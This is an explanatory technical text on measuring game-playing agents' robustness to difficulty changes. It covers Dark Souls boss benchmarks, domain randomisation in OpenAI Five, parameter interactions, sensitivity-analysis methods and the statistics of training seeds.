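The floor effect is even stronger in Dark Souls, an action role-playing game known for its difficult fights against powerful enemies called bosses. Most results are exactly zero. *DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, August 2026) turned all 22 boss fights of the remastered version into separate tasks for agents.

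Each task starts from a saved game that fixes the character's strength, equipment and position. The agent normally sees a greyscale image of the screen and chooses one of 14 actions, including moving, attacking, rolling, healing and parrying. The software holds each action for a quarter of a second and keeps the camera on the boss. The fight ends when either side dies or after 7,200 actions, about half an hour. The game has its own randomness. When the researchers replayed the same inputs ten times from one save, the fights began to differ at the twelfth step.

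They tested five methods on five bosses, using the same low-level character throughout:

| Method | How it plays or learns | Wins against the Asylum Demon | Wins against the other four bosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks actions at random | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Script | Heals below 40% health, otherwise alternates between stepping forward and attacking | 63 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| SCOPE | Evolves a small policy that works from a compressed image | 1,065 of 5,000 | 0 of 20,000 |
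| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 5 of 1,971 | 0 of 19,308 |
| DQN | Reinforcement learning | 8 of 2,469 | 0 of 32,978 |

The Asylum Demon is the tutorial boss, with slow attacks that are easy to see coming. The other four were the Capra Demon, who fights alongside two dogs in a cramped arena; Chaos Witch Quelaag, who covers the ground in lava; the pair Ornstein and Smough; and Gwyn, the fast final boss.

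The PPO and DQN results are weak evidence of what those algorithms could eventually learn. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, a ten-thousandth of ALEM's main training budget. The reward also gave them little guidance. Winning added 100 points and dying subtracted 10, while removing all of a boss's health added only 1 point on top of the points for winning. An agent that halved the boss's health before dying would score about −9.75, against −10.25 for one that did no damage. Both algorithms stayed near −10 throughout.

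A row of zeros doesn't show how close the agents came to winning, so Gezgin and colleagues also measured survival time and damage. Against the Capra Demon and Gwyn, the median fight lasted between 7 and 19 seconds, depending on the method. The script removed only about 7 of the Capra Demon's 771 health points. Against Quelaag, the agents lasted 52 to 68 seconds but still did almost no damage, because she approaches slowly and her lava and ranged attacks killed them before they engaged her.

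### The same bosses with a level-50 character

The researchers then made the fights easier by giving the character level-50 stats, with much more health, stamina and weapon damage. They ran only SCOPE, on all 22 bosses. SCOPE is a training method, so this presumably tested whether evolution could find a winning policy with the stronger character, not how well the earlier policies transferred zero-shot.

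SCOPE won 96% of its fights against the Capra Demon, compared with none of 5,000 before. It also won 88% against the Taurus Demon, 16% against Pinwheel and 8% against the Bell Gargoyles. Most of the other bosses remained unbeaten, including Quelaag, Ornstein and Smough, and Gwyn. The Capra Demon is the only boss known to have gone from unbeaten to beaten, because the Taurus Demon, Pinwheel and the Bell Gargoyles were not among the five bosses tested with the weaker character.

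A simple calculation shows how better stats can have such a large effect. Suppose the player and the boss just trade blows. The player has health H and deals d damage every t seconds. The boss has health B and deals a damage every u seconds. Ignoring rounding and healing:

time to kill the boss = B × t / d

time until the player dies = H × u / a

The player wins if the first time is shorter, which means:

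(H × d × u) / (B × a × t) > 1

Health and damage are multiplied together, so doubling both makes the left-hand side four times as large. Suppose a boss has the Capra Demon's 771 health and takes off 100 points every two seconds, while the player strikes once a second. (Every number except 771 is invented, and the example leaves out the dogs.) A player with 500 health who deals 30 damage per strike needs about 26 seconds to win but dies after 10. With 1,000 health and 100 damage, the player needs about 8 seconds and could survive for 20, so they win without dodging.

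Extra weapon damage is useless against the Bed of Chaos, however, because this boss has a single unit of health. To win, the player must destroy two targets in the arena while the floor collapses into pits that kill instantly, whatever the character's health. Seath the Scaleless is invulnerable until the player leaves him to find and break a crystal elsewhere in the arena, so no improvement in d helps before then.

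SCOPE's scoring rule may have made these bosses even harder to learn. It adds the percentage of health the player has left to the percentage the boss has lost. An agent that stays unharmed and does no damage scores 100, while one that dies on the way to the second target at the Bed of Chaos scores 0. Evolution would therefore tend to favour caution over the risks that could lead to a win.

### Using an advantage to diagnose a failure

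The two games support a rough rule. If an agent still fails when given a large advantage, as it does against the Bed of Chaos, it probably lacks a skill. If the advantage removes the failure, as it does against the Capra Demon, the original settings were probably too demanding for the way the agent plays.

ALEM gives the rule some independent support. Relaxing the requirements did not help Gemma-4-31B, which scored 8.8% for coordination on Hard and 8.6% on Easy. In another test on Hard, Gemma scored only 0.7% when the researchers gave it a guide to the game that did not explain how to act together. The score rose to 8.8% when they added the rules for joint actions and pointed out which nearby targets needed teammates. Knowing how to cooperate therefore mattered far more than the value of α. Removing messages between players also lowered Gemma's coordination score on Hard, to 3.8%.

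Gemma also did poorly at ordinary play. It earned 7.3% of the ordinary reward in the full game on Hard and 12.8% when it played alone. Teamwork made the game harder, but Gemma still missed most of the reward without it.

The rule works only if the advantage eases whatever causes the failure. Extra health is a poor test of whether an agent can beat the Bed of Chaos, because its pits kill the character regardless of health. Continued failure there is informative only because the game's rules explain why health and damage cannot solve the problem. The advantage must also be large enough. Gwyn is the final boss, so a level-50 character may have a much smaller edge over him than over the Capra Demon. SCOPE's failure against Gwyn could come from poor dodging or from health and damage values that are still too harsh. Making the character invulnerable would help to tell which, since an agent that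 still could not win would not be failing for lack of health.

A success with the advantage is also ambiguous. As the calculation shows, a strong enough character can win by trading blows, so the policy that beat the Capra Demon may never have learned to dodge or to deal with the dogs. In that case, both a hard setting and missing skills contributed to the weaker character's failure, and the advantage only made those skills unnecessary.

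The evidence from Dark Souls is also thin. Only SCOPE was tested with the stronger character, and another method might have beaten bosses that SCOPE did not. The simple script would have been an obvious second method to test, since it did three times as well as SCOPE against the Asylum Demon. Gezgin and colleagues do not state how many fights the percentages come from. All four are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 fights per boss, the size of one SCOPE generation. If so, the 8% against the Bell Gargoyles is just two wins, and SCOPE may have failed to beat some bosses only by chance. A boss that it could beat 5% of the time would have a 28% chance of going unbeaten in 25 fights.

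The Capra Demon result would be more informative if researchers tested the policy that wins at level 50 with less and less health and recorded how often it avoids an attack. If it wins only by trading blows, its win rate should drop sharply near the point where the boss would kill it first, whereas a policy that has learned to dodge should keep winning with even less health.

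## Dota 2: training on randomised health and starting strength

With a stronger Dark Souls character, SCOPE went from never beating the Capra Demon to nearly always beating it. OpenAI gave its agents a similar advantage in the strategy game Dota 2, but only during training, and it randomised the size of the advantage. The agents trained against weakened versions of a monster they would otherwise have learned to avoid, then faced it at full strength in real matches. Whether this kind of domain randomisation also makes an agent robust depends partly on what the training maximises.

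### Maximising an average

Let p be the distribution that the settings come from, so that p(m) is the chance of drawing setting m. Training with domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest value of:

J_p(π) = p(m₁) × J(π, m₁) + p(m₂) × J(π, m₂) + …

This is the agent's expected return averaged over every setting it might meet. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the same objective in a form that also covers multipliers drawn from a continuous range.

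A policy can have the highest average return and still do badly in one setting. Suppose half the Crafter episodes have normal zombie damage and half have triple damage. The table compares three policies, using invented returns.

| Policy | Normal damage | Triple damage | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fights zombies | 18 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Always hides from zombies | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 |
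| Fights, but hides after a blow of triple damage | 18 | 8 | 13 | 8 |

An agent without memory can't use the last policy. Of the other two, training favours always fighting, even though it scores only 4 when zombies hit hard. If the goal were the best worst-case score, the agent should always hide. Hiding also has the higher average once triple damage occurs in more than 6/11 of episodes (about 55%), so the distribution researchers choose also determines how cautious the agent will be.

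Control engineers make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, point out that worst-case methods may not scale well to complex systems. Average performance is much easier to optimise, because the algorithm can draw a setting, play an episode and update the policy as usual.

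### Working out the setting during play

The last policy in the table records how much health the first blow took. If the player lost 6 points instead of 2, it hides for the rest of the episode. This raises the average to 13, but with triple damage the policy still scores a point less than one that always hides, because the player loses most of its health before the policy can detect the higher damage.

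Randomised training encourages an agent to learn this sort of inference. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats each episode as a game with a hidden setting drawn at the start. The best policy for such a game generally needs memory.

Fujinami and colleagues give a simple example in which a controller has to keep a number x close to zero. At each step the system multiplies x by a, which is either 1.1 or −1.1 throughout, and the controller adds a correction u. If the correction is a fixed multiple of the current value, u = kx, then k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 when a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a is −1.1, so no single value of k works for both.

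A controller that stores the previous value of x can handle both cases with the rule u = −0.21 × (previous x). The previous value usually has the same sign as the current one when a is 1.1, and the opposite sign when a is −1.1. The correction therefore tends to push x towards zero in both cases, even though the controller never calculates a. A game-playing agent might likewise adapt to a multiplier without representing it as a number.

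Some multipliers take much longer to infer than the damage multiplier. In the earlier spawn-rate example, an agent that started with even odds and could see every zombie would need about 20 widely spaced observations, on average, to be 95% sure that the rate had doubled.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy with memory loses little by not knowing the setting in advance. Its total shortfall from a specialist grows roughly as the square root of the episode's length, or more slowly if there are a limited number of clearly different settings. With square-root growth, an episode 100 times as long has about 10 times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per step is about 90% smaller.

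One condition is that the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other in a limited time. Death in a survival game breaks this condition, and the shortfall can then grow in proportion to the length of the episode. At 4.5 times normal zombie damage, for example, the first blow kills a Crafter player, who then can't use what it revealed. *Poke and Strike* (2025), a paper on robots that handle unfamiliar objects, describes a related difficulty: the actions that best reveal a hidden parameter may not be the best ones for performing the task.

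### The one-against-one bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. OpenAI first trained a bot to play a simpler one-against-one version, and the bot learned entirely by playing against itself.

OpenAI (2018) recalled that in March 2017 this bot could beat other bots but became confused against people. The developers then randomised the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties, only during training, and the bot began to beat people. Later, when one test player kept winning, they increased the randomisation and the player started to lose.

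OpenAI said the randomisation was meant to force the bot to explore more strategies. A bot that always plays a copy of itself from the same starting position may see only a narrow range of situations. If its opponent starts with more health or speed, a familiar attack may fail and the bot has to try something else.

The account suggests that randomisation helped, but it only compares the bot before and after the change. OpenAI published no results for a bot trained for just as long without randomisation, so extra training or other improvements may also have contributed.

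People also kept finding ways to beat the bot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three kinds of successful exploit. In one, the player bought items that gave a large speed advantage at the start and used it to kill the bot early. This worked even though the bot's training had included units of different speeds, probably because meeting faster opponents in training did not prepare it for one whose whole plan depended on being faster.

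### What OpenAI Five randomised

OpenAI reused these randomisations in OpenAI Five, the system that played the full five-against-five game. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list what varied between training games:

| Feature | What changed | Measured effect |
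|---|---|---|
| Starting strength | Each hero's level, experience, gold, armour, movement speed, health and mana regeneration, magic resistance, strength, intellect and agility varied around their usual values | None isolated |
| Roshan, a powerful neutral monster | Health between zero and the full value | None isolated |
| Lanes, the three main paths across the map | Each hero had a random set of lanes and lost reward for leaving them | Little benefit |
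| Heroes | Random teams from the available pool | Cost of a larger pool measured, but not the benefit of random teams |
| Items | Purchases swapped, added or removed from a standard list | None isolated |

Berner and colleagues randomised the training games for three reasons. Agents rarely discover a reward that requires a long and exact series of actions. They may also settle for a mediocre strategy if the game is repetitive. Finally, they need experience of a wide variety of situations to be robust against human players.

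The researchers added the lane rule to correct a mediocre strategy. The agents had begun to move around as a group of five and fight whoever they met, which earned quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The rule was meant to spread the heroes out, but it made little difference when the researchers compared training with and without it. The other randomisations may also have had little effect, even if they seemed sensible.

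OpenAI Five was hard to exploit. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins, but OpenAI Five still won 99.0% of the rest. However, it had also played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself, to keep it from forgetting how to beat other strategies, so we can't tell from the public games how much of its success came from randomised health or starting strength.

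### Why OpenAI weakened Roshan

Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill Roshan. Berner and colleagues explain that by the time the agents were strong enough, they would already have learned never to go near it. Randomising Roshan's health made some fights much easier.

As an illustration, suppose Roshan's health is equally likely to be any value up to full, and a beginner team can remove 5% of full health before it dies or has to retreat. If Roshan always had full health, the team would never win and would learn only that attacking is a mistake. With varied health, it could win 5% of games, which is enough to discover the reward. As the team improves, it can win at more of the health values without any change to the range. Once it can remove half of Roshan's full health, it could win 50% of games.

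OpenAI Five's input includes the health of visible units, so the agents don't need to infer how strong Roshan is. They can learn to attack Roshan when its health is low, then at higher health as they improve.

Randomisation can help an agent in three ways, and the Roshan example mostly involves two of them: aiding exploration and acting as a curriculum. Weak versions of Roshan let the agents discover that killing it is rewarded, and the easier fights prepare them for harder ones. Much the same may have happened in Crafter, where agents trained on an easier version did as well in the normal game as agents that had trained there.

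Robustness, the third possible benefit, matters less here. In a real match, an undamaged Roshan has full health, which is the hardest case in the training range. The agents don't need to handle an undamaged Roshan with less health, although practice against one may help when another team has already wounded it. Randomising heroes' starting strength is more likely to improve robustness. In real matches, heroes all start with their normal strength but soon pull ahead or fall behind, and random starts give the agents more practice in uneven fights.

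These explanations are plausible, but Berner and colleagues do not report a training run that fixed only Roshan's health or only the heroes' starting strength. OpenAI Five might have learned to kill Roshan even if his health had not been randomised. Berner and colleagues say the size and cost of their experiments made it impractical to test every detail.

A smaller experiment could separate the three effects. One group of agents would train with Roshan always at full health, a second with his health set anywhere between zero and full, and a third with his health either very low or full. If the third group killed a full-health Roshan more often than the first, discovering the reward would be enough to help. If the second group did better still, that would suggest that training on intermediate health values also helps. To measure robustness, the researchers would then test all three groups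 against a Roshan with more health than any of them had met in training, such as 1.2 times his full health.

### The cost of a wider range

Variety can slow learning. Berner and colleagues compared training with 80 heroes to training with the usual 17, using only five of the heroes in the test games. With 80, the agents learned at about 80% of the usual speed, which is a modest slowdown for so many more heroes, though the comparison covered only the early part of training.

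A wider range can also make the final policy more cautious. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) measured the benefits of randomisation on a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed physics. For the other, they multiplied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. They then tested both policies on 1,000 episodes with random physics.

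| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in randomised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 428 | 440 |
| Randomised physics | 398 | 643 |

The best possible policy for the randomised tests must average at least 643 points, so the fixed-physics policy scored at least 203 points below it. That gap is too large to come from chance differences between the 1,000 test episodes, though luck in training might explain some of it.

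The 30-point difference in training is harder to interpret because the two policies were trained under different conditions. Haridevan and colleagues take it as a sign of more conservative learning. Comparing the policies' scores with every factor set to 1 would show how much randomisation lowered performance at the nominal setting, but the researchers do not report that test.

Other experiments suggest that a moderate range of randomisation is often best. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to four ranges of increasing width. In tests centred on the nominal setting, the narrow range often beat no randomisation, while wider ranges could lose some of that gain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tried three ranges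 for a walking robot. The robot's average error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.20 with the chosen range.

Good results at the nominal setting can also be misleading. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as often in simulation as the policies trained with it. When that policy ran on the real bicycle, strong vibrations made the bicycle fall immediately.

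Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises measuring the important parameters as accurately as possible, randomising only over what remains uncertain, and then testing at both the nominal setting and settings left out of training. A game's designers know its parameters exactly, so they are uncertain only about which settings the agent will face later. If monster health might rise by up to 20% in the next update, training on multipliers up to 5 could make the agent needlessly cautious.

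### Widening the range during training

Researchers can also start with a narrow range and widen it as the agent improves. The simplest way is to follow a schedule, which widens the range whether or not the agent is ready. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the range for four physical parameters of a pole on a cart grew steadily from 0 to 10% either side of their normal values over 500 episodes.

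DORAEMON, a method from 2023, spreads out the training distribution only while the agent succeeds often enough. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) used it to train an agent that adjusts a simulated laser to produce short, intense pulses. The hidden parameter, B, controls how much the equipment distorts the pulse, and experts estimate it at about 2. An episode counted as a success if the final pulse reached 65% of the highest possible intensity, and the distribution could keep spreading while more than half of the episodes succeeded.

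The researchers compared this with a hand-set range, using the same learning algorithm for both. The table shows the average peak intensity over ten test episodes, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Training range for B | Test at B = 1.68 | Test at B = 2.08 | Test at B = 2.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5, set by hand | 88.7% | 86.1% | 79.3% |
| Up to 1 to 3.5, set by DORAEMON | 86.0% | 85.1% | 79.3% |

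DORAEMON did slightly worse near the expected value and no better on average at 2.87, even though 2.87 lies outside the range set by hand. It exceeded 80% intensity at 2.87 in four of the ten episodes, compared with two for the other agent, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

The experiment was also a weak test of the success threshold. The distribution spread over the whole range within the first few of its 20 updates, so the threshold barely slowed it. A comparison with an agent that trained on a wide range from the start might have shown whether gradual widening helped, but the paper's figures for that agent contradict each other. In one table, every test pulse at B = 1.68 reached at least 83% of the maximum, while in another only half reached 80%.

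Like average return, a threshold on average success can hide a weakness. An agent that always survives at normal zombie damage but never at triple damage succeeds half the time if both are equally common. To prevent this, the algorithm could require a minimum success rate at the hardest setting before extending the range.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use a different stopping rule. They train several networks to predict the agent's future reward and compare the predictions on a small set of recordings from the target environment. If the predictions disagree too much, the researchers widen the range and train further. The method requires these recordings, which the designer of an unreleased game update may already have.

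### Preparing for changes outside the training range

Even a well-chosen range may leave out a change the agent later meets. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested whether randomised training helps with unfamiliar problems. They worked with language models that had to choose the right software tool, such as a weather lookup program, and give it the right inputs.

The researchers trained a small model on requests with three kinds of disturbance: misspelled or reworded text, extra tools that resembled the right one, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost. They left out runtime errors, in which the first attempt to use a tool fails and the model has to try again. They compared it with a published version of the same model trained on undisturbed requests. The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell under each disturbance, in percentage points.

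| Disturbance | Used in randomised training? | Drop after ordinary training | Drop after randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed text | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools | Yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading tool information | Yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Runtime errors | No | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomised training helped the model handle runtime errors, which it had never practised, but did not help with extra tools, which it had practised. In this experiment, accuracy on undisturbed requests was about the same after randomised training (64.3%) as after ordinary training (63.8%).

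Zhou and colleagues think the model had become more persistent. Its failures on the runtime-error tests fell from 808 to 702. It gave up without retrying in about 140 fewer cases, but retried with a wrong call in about 34 more. A habit of retrying could plausibly help with many kinds of error, whereas telling similar tools apart may require an ability that the small model lacks.

Part of the improvement may come from undoing harm done by ordinary training. Runtime errors lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points before either kind of training, and by almost the same amount after randomised training. Ordinary training increased the drop to 31.5 points. The randomised model still got about 41% of these tests right, compared with 37% for the untrained model.

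In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also left misleading tool information out of training. Accuracy on that disturbance rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when they included it in a training set of the same size. Training only on other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement.

Training a game agent on random monster health might likewise teach it a habit that helps when monsters hit harder, such as retreating early. But it might not keep the agent from starving when food runs down faster. Researchers can find out only by testing the agent on changes they left out of training.

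## What changing one parameter at a time cannot show

Suppose a player with 9 health fights an enemy with 4 health, and each deals 2 damage in every exchange of blows. The fight lasts two exchanges, and the player loses 4 health. If the enemy's health doubles, the fight lasts four exchanges and the player loses 8. If the enemy's damage doubles instead, the player loses 4 in each of the two exchanges, again 8 in total. The player survives either change with 1 health left. If both double, the player would lose 4 in each of four exchanges, or 16 in total, and therefore dies.

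A researcher who raises enemy health alone to as much as twice its normal value, and then separately does the same with enemy damage, will see the player survive every fight. But raising both to 1.5 times their normal values kills the player, who takes three blows of 3 damage and loses all 9 health.

This is an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. If J is the score at a given pair of multipliers, the interaction from doubling both is:

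interaction = J(2, 2) − J(2, 1) − J(1, 2) + J(1, 1)

Damage taken is 4 at baseline, 8 when either parameter changes alone and 16 when both change, so the interaction is 16 − 8 − 8 + 4 = 4. Adding the separate effects predicts 12 damage, enough to kill the player, so a researcher who recorded damage in both sweeps could have seen the danger. Recording only survival would not have revealed it, because the player survives throughout both sweeps.

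Interactions are likely in combat games because the effects of enemy health and damage multiply, as in the Dark Souls calculation. The number of fights multiplies the total again, so doubling enemy health, enemy damage and the number of fights makes an agent take roughly eight times the damage.

An interaction can also make a change less harmful. In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues tested six programs on four simple games, with 500 plays per game. The programs are planners, not trained networks, and try out actions in a simulator of the game before each move. The researchers replaced a quarter of all actions with random ones in the game, in the simulator or in both. The table gives the average win rates of three of the programs.

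| Program | No noise | Noise in the game | Noise in the simulator | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89.0% | 40.3% | 63.8% | 49.8% |
| Return42 | 81.6% | 34.0% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| OLMCTS | 82.5% | 68.5% | 83.1% | 74.8% |

Return42's win rate fell about 48 points with noise in the game alone and 43 with noise in the simulator alone. Together these losses exceed its win rate without noise, yet with both kinds of noise it lost only 31 points. This is probably because a noisy simulator lets the program plan for the game's random actions, so much of the loss comes from the mismatch between the game and the simulator.

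### How little of the space single sweeps reach

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, has long faced the same problem. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues explain it with a cube in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017).

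Three parameters can be scaled so that every possible setting is a point in a cube with sides of length 1 and the original game at the centre. Changing one parameter at a time moves the setting in a straight line from the centre, at most to the middle of a face, a distance of ½. All the tested points therefore lie within the ball that just touches the cube's faces. This ball fills π/6, or 52%, of the cube. With four parameters the equivalent ball fills π²/32, or 31%, and with ten it fills 0.25%.

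The share shrinks because of the corners, where every parameter is at one end of its range. Varying one parameter from the centre goes no further than the middle of a face, and with k parameters a corner is √k times as far from the centre as that. Ten parameters give 1,024 corners, each 3.2 times as far from the centre as the end of a sweep.

Even these percentages overstate what the sweeps cover, because the sweeps test only a cross of straight lines inside the ball. In the fight example, if both multipliers range from 0 to 2, the player dies at about 17% of the possible settings, and none of those settings lies on the cross. One of them, (1.5, 1.5), is well inside the circle.

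Interactions between parameters matter more than volume in judging what the sweeps miss. If the parameters' effects add up, a researcher can calculate the score at every corner from the sweeps, however many parameters there are. But if the effects interact, sweeps of just two parameters can mislead. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

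### Testing combinations

The simplest remedy is a factorial grid, which tests every combination of a few values for each parameter. Testing four parameters at multipliers of 1 and 2 takes 2⁴ = 16 settings. This reveals every interaction among the doubled values but misses effects that appear only between 1 and 2. Testing five values per parameter would take 5⁴ = 625 settings.

Morris screening spreads a smaller number of tests over the whole space. The researcher picks a random setting and moves one parameter by a step, Δ. That parameter stays where it is while the next one moves, until each has moved once. Every step gives an effect for the parameter that moved:

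effect of parameter i = [J(after the step) − J(before the step)] / Δ

After repeating this from perhaps ten random starting points, the researcher calculates the average size of each parameter's effects and how much they vary. A parameter with a large average effect is important. If its effects vary widely, either they depend on the other parameters or the outcome responds nonlinearly to the parameter itself, and this method cannot be used to distinguish the two. In the fight example, when enemy damage doubles, the agent loses an extra 4 health against the original enemy but an extra 8 against one with double health.

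Sobol indices divide the variation in score among the parameters. The researcher draws all the multipliers at random from chosen ranges and calculates the variance, V, of the resulting scores. The first-order index is the share of V that one parameter explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[J | mᵢ]) / V

E[J | mᵢ] is the average score at one value of parameter i while all the others vary. The total index also includes every interaction in which the parameter takes part:

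Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[J | all multipliers except mᵢ]) / V

If both multipliers in the fight are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, enemy health alone explains 24% of the variance in the score and enemy damage alone explains 31%. The remaining 45% comes from their interaction. Both total indices include this interaction, so they are 69% for health and 76% for damage, and add up to more than 100%.

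The indices depend on the ranges the researcher chooses. They also measure how much the score varies, which is not the same as brittleness.

The table shows how many settings each method needs, given five values per parameter in the sweeps, ten starting points for Morris screening and a base sample of 1,000 for the Sobol indices.

| Method | Formula | 4 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
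| Single sweeps | 1 + 4k | 17 | 41 |
| Grid with two values | 2ᵏ | 16 | 1,024 |
| Grid with five values | 5ᵏ | 625 | 9,765,625 |
| Morris screening | 10(k + 1) | 50 | 110 |
| Sobol indices | 1,000(k + 2) | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Testing a fixed agent takes many episodes at each setting, but these need little compute. Retraining reference agents needs much more. At JAXtari's average of 32 minutes per training run, training three references at each of 16 settings would take about 26 hours, and doing so at each of 625 settings would take 1,000 hours.

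### Searching for failures

A researcher who only wants to know whether a bad combination exists can search for one. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called IRTest, in which a neural network predicts which tests an agent will fail. The network first learns from the failures of a different agent on the same task. IRTest then tests the agent being studied, mostly in situations where the network predicts failure and otherwise in situations chosen at random. It retrains the network on the new results after every 5,000 tests.

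Yang and colleagues ran 150,000 tests on each of three tasks. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged walker crosses pits, stumps and grass, and ten numbers set the length of each stretch of terrain, much like ten difficulty parameters. In the other two tasks, teams chase prey or move to landmarks without colliding, and 60 numbers describe each test. IRTest found failures at a higher rate than random testing in all three tasks.

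The researchers also checked the network's predictions against 200,000 recorded tests of the real agent. The table shows how the predictions changed when IRTest drew 5% of its tests at random.

| Task | Predicted failures that were real | Real failures that the network predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing prey | 5.8% → 31.5% | 55.5% → 14.4% |
| Moving to landmarks | 13.7% → 71.5% | 36.8% → 43.5% |
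| BipedalWalker | 17.2% → 45.1% | 41.1% → 15.8% |

In the chasing and walking tasks, the network's predictions became more reliable but covered fewer of the failures. A search like this can keep returning to one weakness and overlook others. The random tests can find those others, but only slowly when they make up 5% of the total. Yang and colleagues also warn that a poor initial network can slow the search in complex systems.

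When researchers search through difficulty multipliers for settings where an agent fails, the easiest failures to find may be at settings that no player could survive. They therefore still need to show that a retrained agent or some other player can succeed at those settings.

### Several changes under one name

Varying one setting sometimes changes several things in the game. Doubling the zombie frequency in Crafter also removes the safe period in daylight, and the difficulty number in Plants vs. Zombies affects the zombies' types, strength and health. A researcher can avoid misreading such a test by listing every rule that uses the setting, then undoing the changes one by one, as Wang and colleagues did with the cards in Slay the Spire 2.

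Some newer benchmarks are designed with a separate control for each change. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands play the piano, and researchers can alter gravity, friction and the hands' starting position individually or in any combination.

### What a single score can hide

Return adds up the rewards for everything an agent does, so it can hide which ability has failed. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simple platform game and then changed its appearance one feature at a time. The agents earned reward for moving forward and lost it for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode counted as a success if the agent covered a distance of 490.

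When the level's layout changed from cyan to red, the average distance fell by only 4%, from 452 to 434, but the success rate fell from 86% to 32%. The agents could still run and jump, but they usually stopped short of the goal. When the researchers applied image filters, such as a change in brightness or colour, distance fell by about 12% and success dropped from 83% to 11%.

Success rates can mislead too. A run that ends at 480 counts as a complete failure, which makes a small loss look large. A policy that only ran right and jumped succeeded 59% of the time, but its return was about −5,000, while the trained agents' returns were a few hundred below zero. A floor effect can also keep the difference in return between two settings small.

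Along with the overall score, a researcher using Crafter could report the success rate for each achievement, the cause of each death and the time spent with no food or water. If faster hunger lowers the score, these figures would show whether the agent starved or was killed by zombies while looking for food.

### Too few trained agents

Two agents trained in the same way can differ a great deal because of chance events in training, which the random seed determines. Suppose the agents' true average scores have a standard deviation of a, and one agent's scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of b. The standard error for n agents that play e episodes each is:

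standard error = √(a² / n + b² / (n × e))

If the standard deviation between agents (a) is 10 points and the standard deviation between one agent's episodes (b) is 20, testing five agents for 20 episodes each gives a standard error of 4.9 points. Testing the same five agents for 200 episodes each lowers it only to 4.5. Training 20 agents and testing each for five episodes lowers it to 3.0, with the same total of 100 episodes as the first test.

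*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the mass and friction of simulated robots. It used five seeds with 20 episodes each and reported 95% bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the results. These intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only five agents to resample. In the Plants vs. Zombies study, five agents averaged 73.4% on level 24 with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. The usual formula for small samples gives a 95% interval of about 16 points either side of that average.

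Using more agents requires more training. Cherepanov and colleagues used ten seeds for each of their 34 comparisons, which took about 500 GPU-hours. But a sweep can also gain precision without more agents, because it tests the same agents at every setting. If the researcher calculates each agent's drop in performance and then computes a confidence interval for the average drop, differences in the agents' general skill largely cancel out.

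### Rankings that change with the setting

The noisy games show how much a ranking can depend on the setting. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues gave the programs points for their place in each game. OLETS came first without noise and last when both the game and the simulator were noisy, while OLMCTS rose from joint fourth to first. OLETS was only one point behind the fifth-placed program, so its last place means little, but its win rate fell from 89% to 50%.

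When the researchers made the simulator give less weight to later points, a different program did worse. YBCRIBER fell from second to last, and its win rate dropped from 89% to 56%, while OLETS stayed first.

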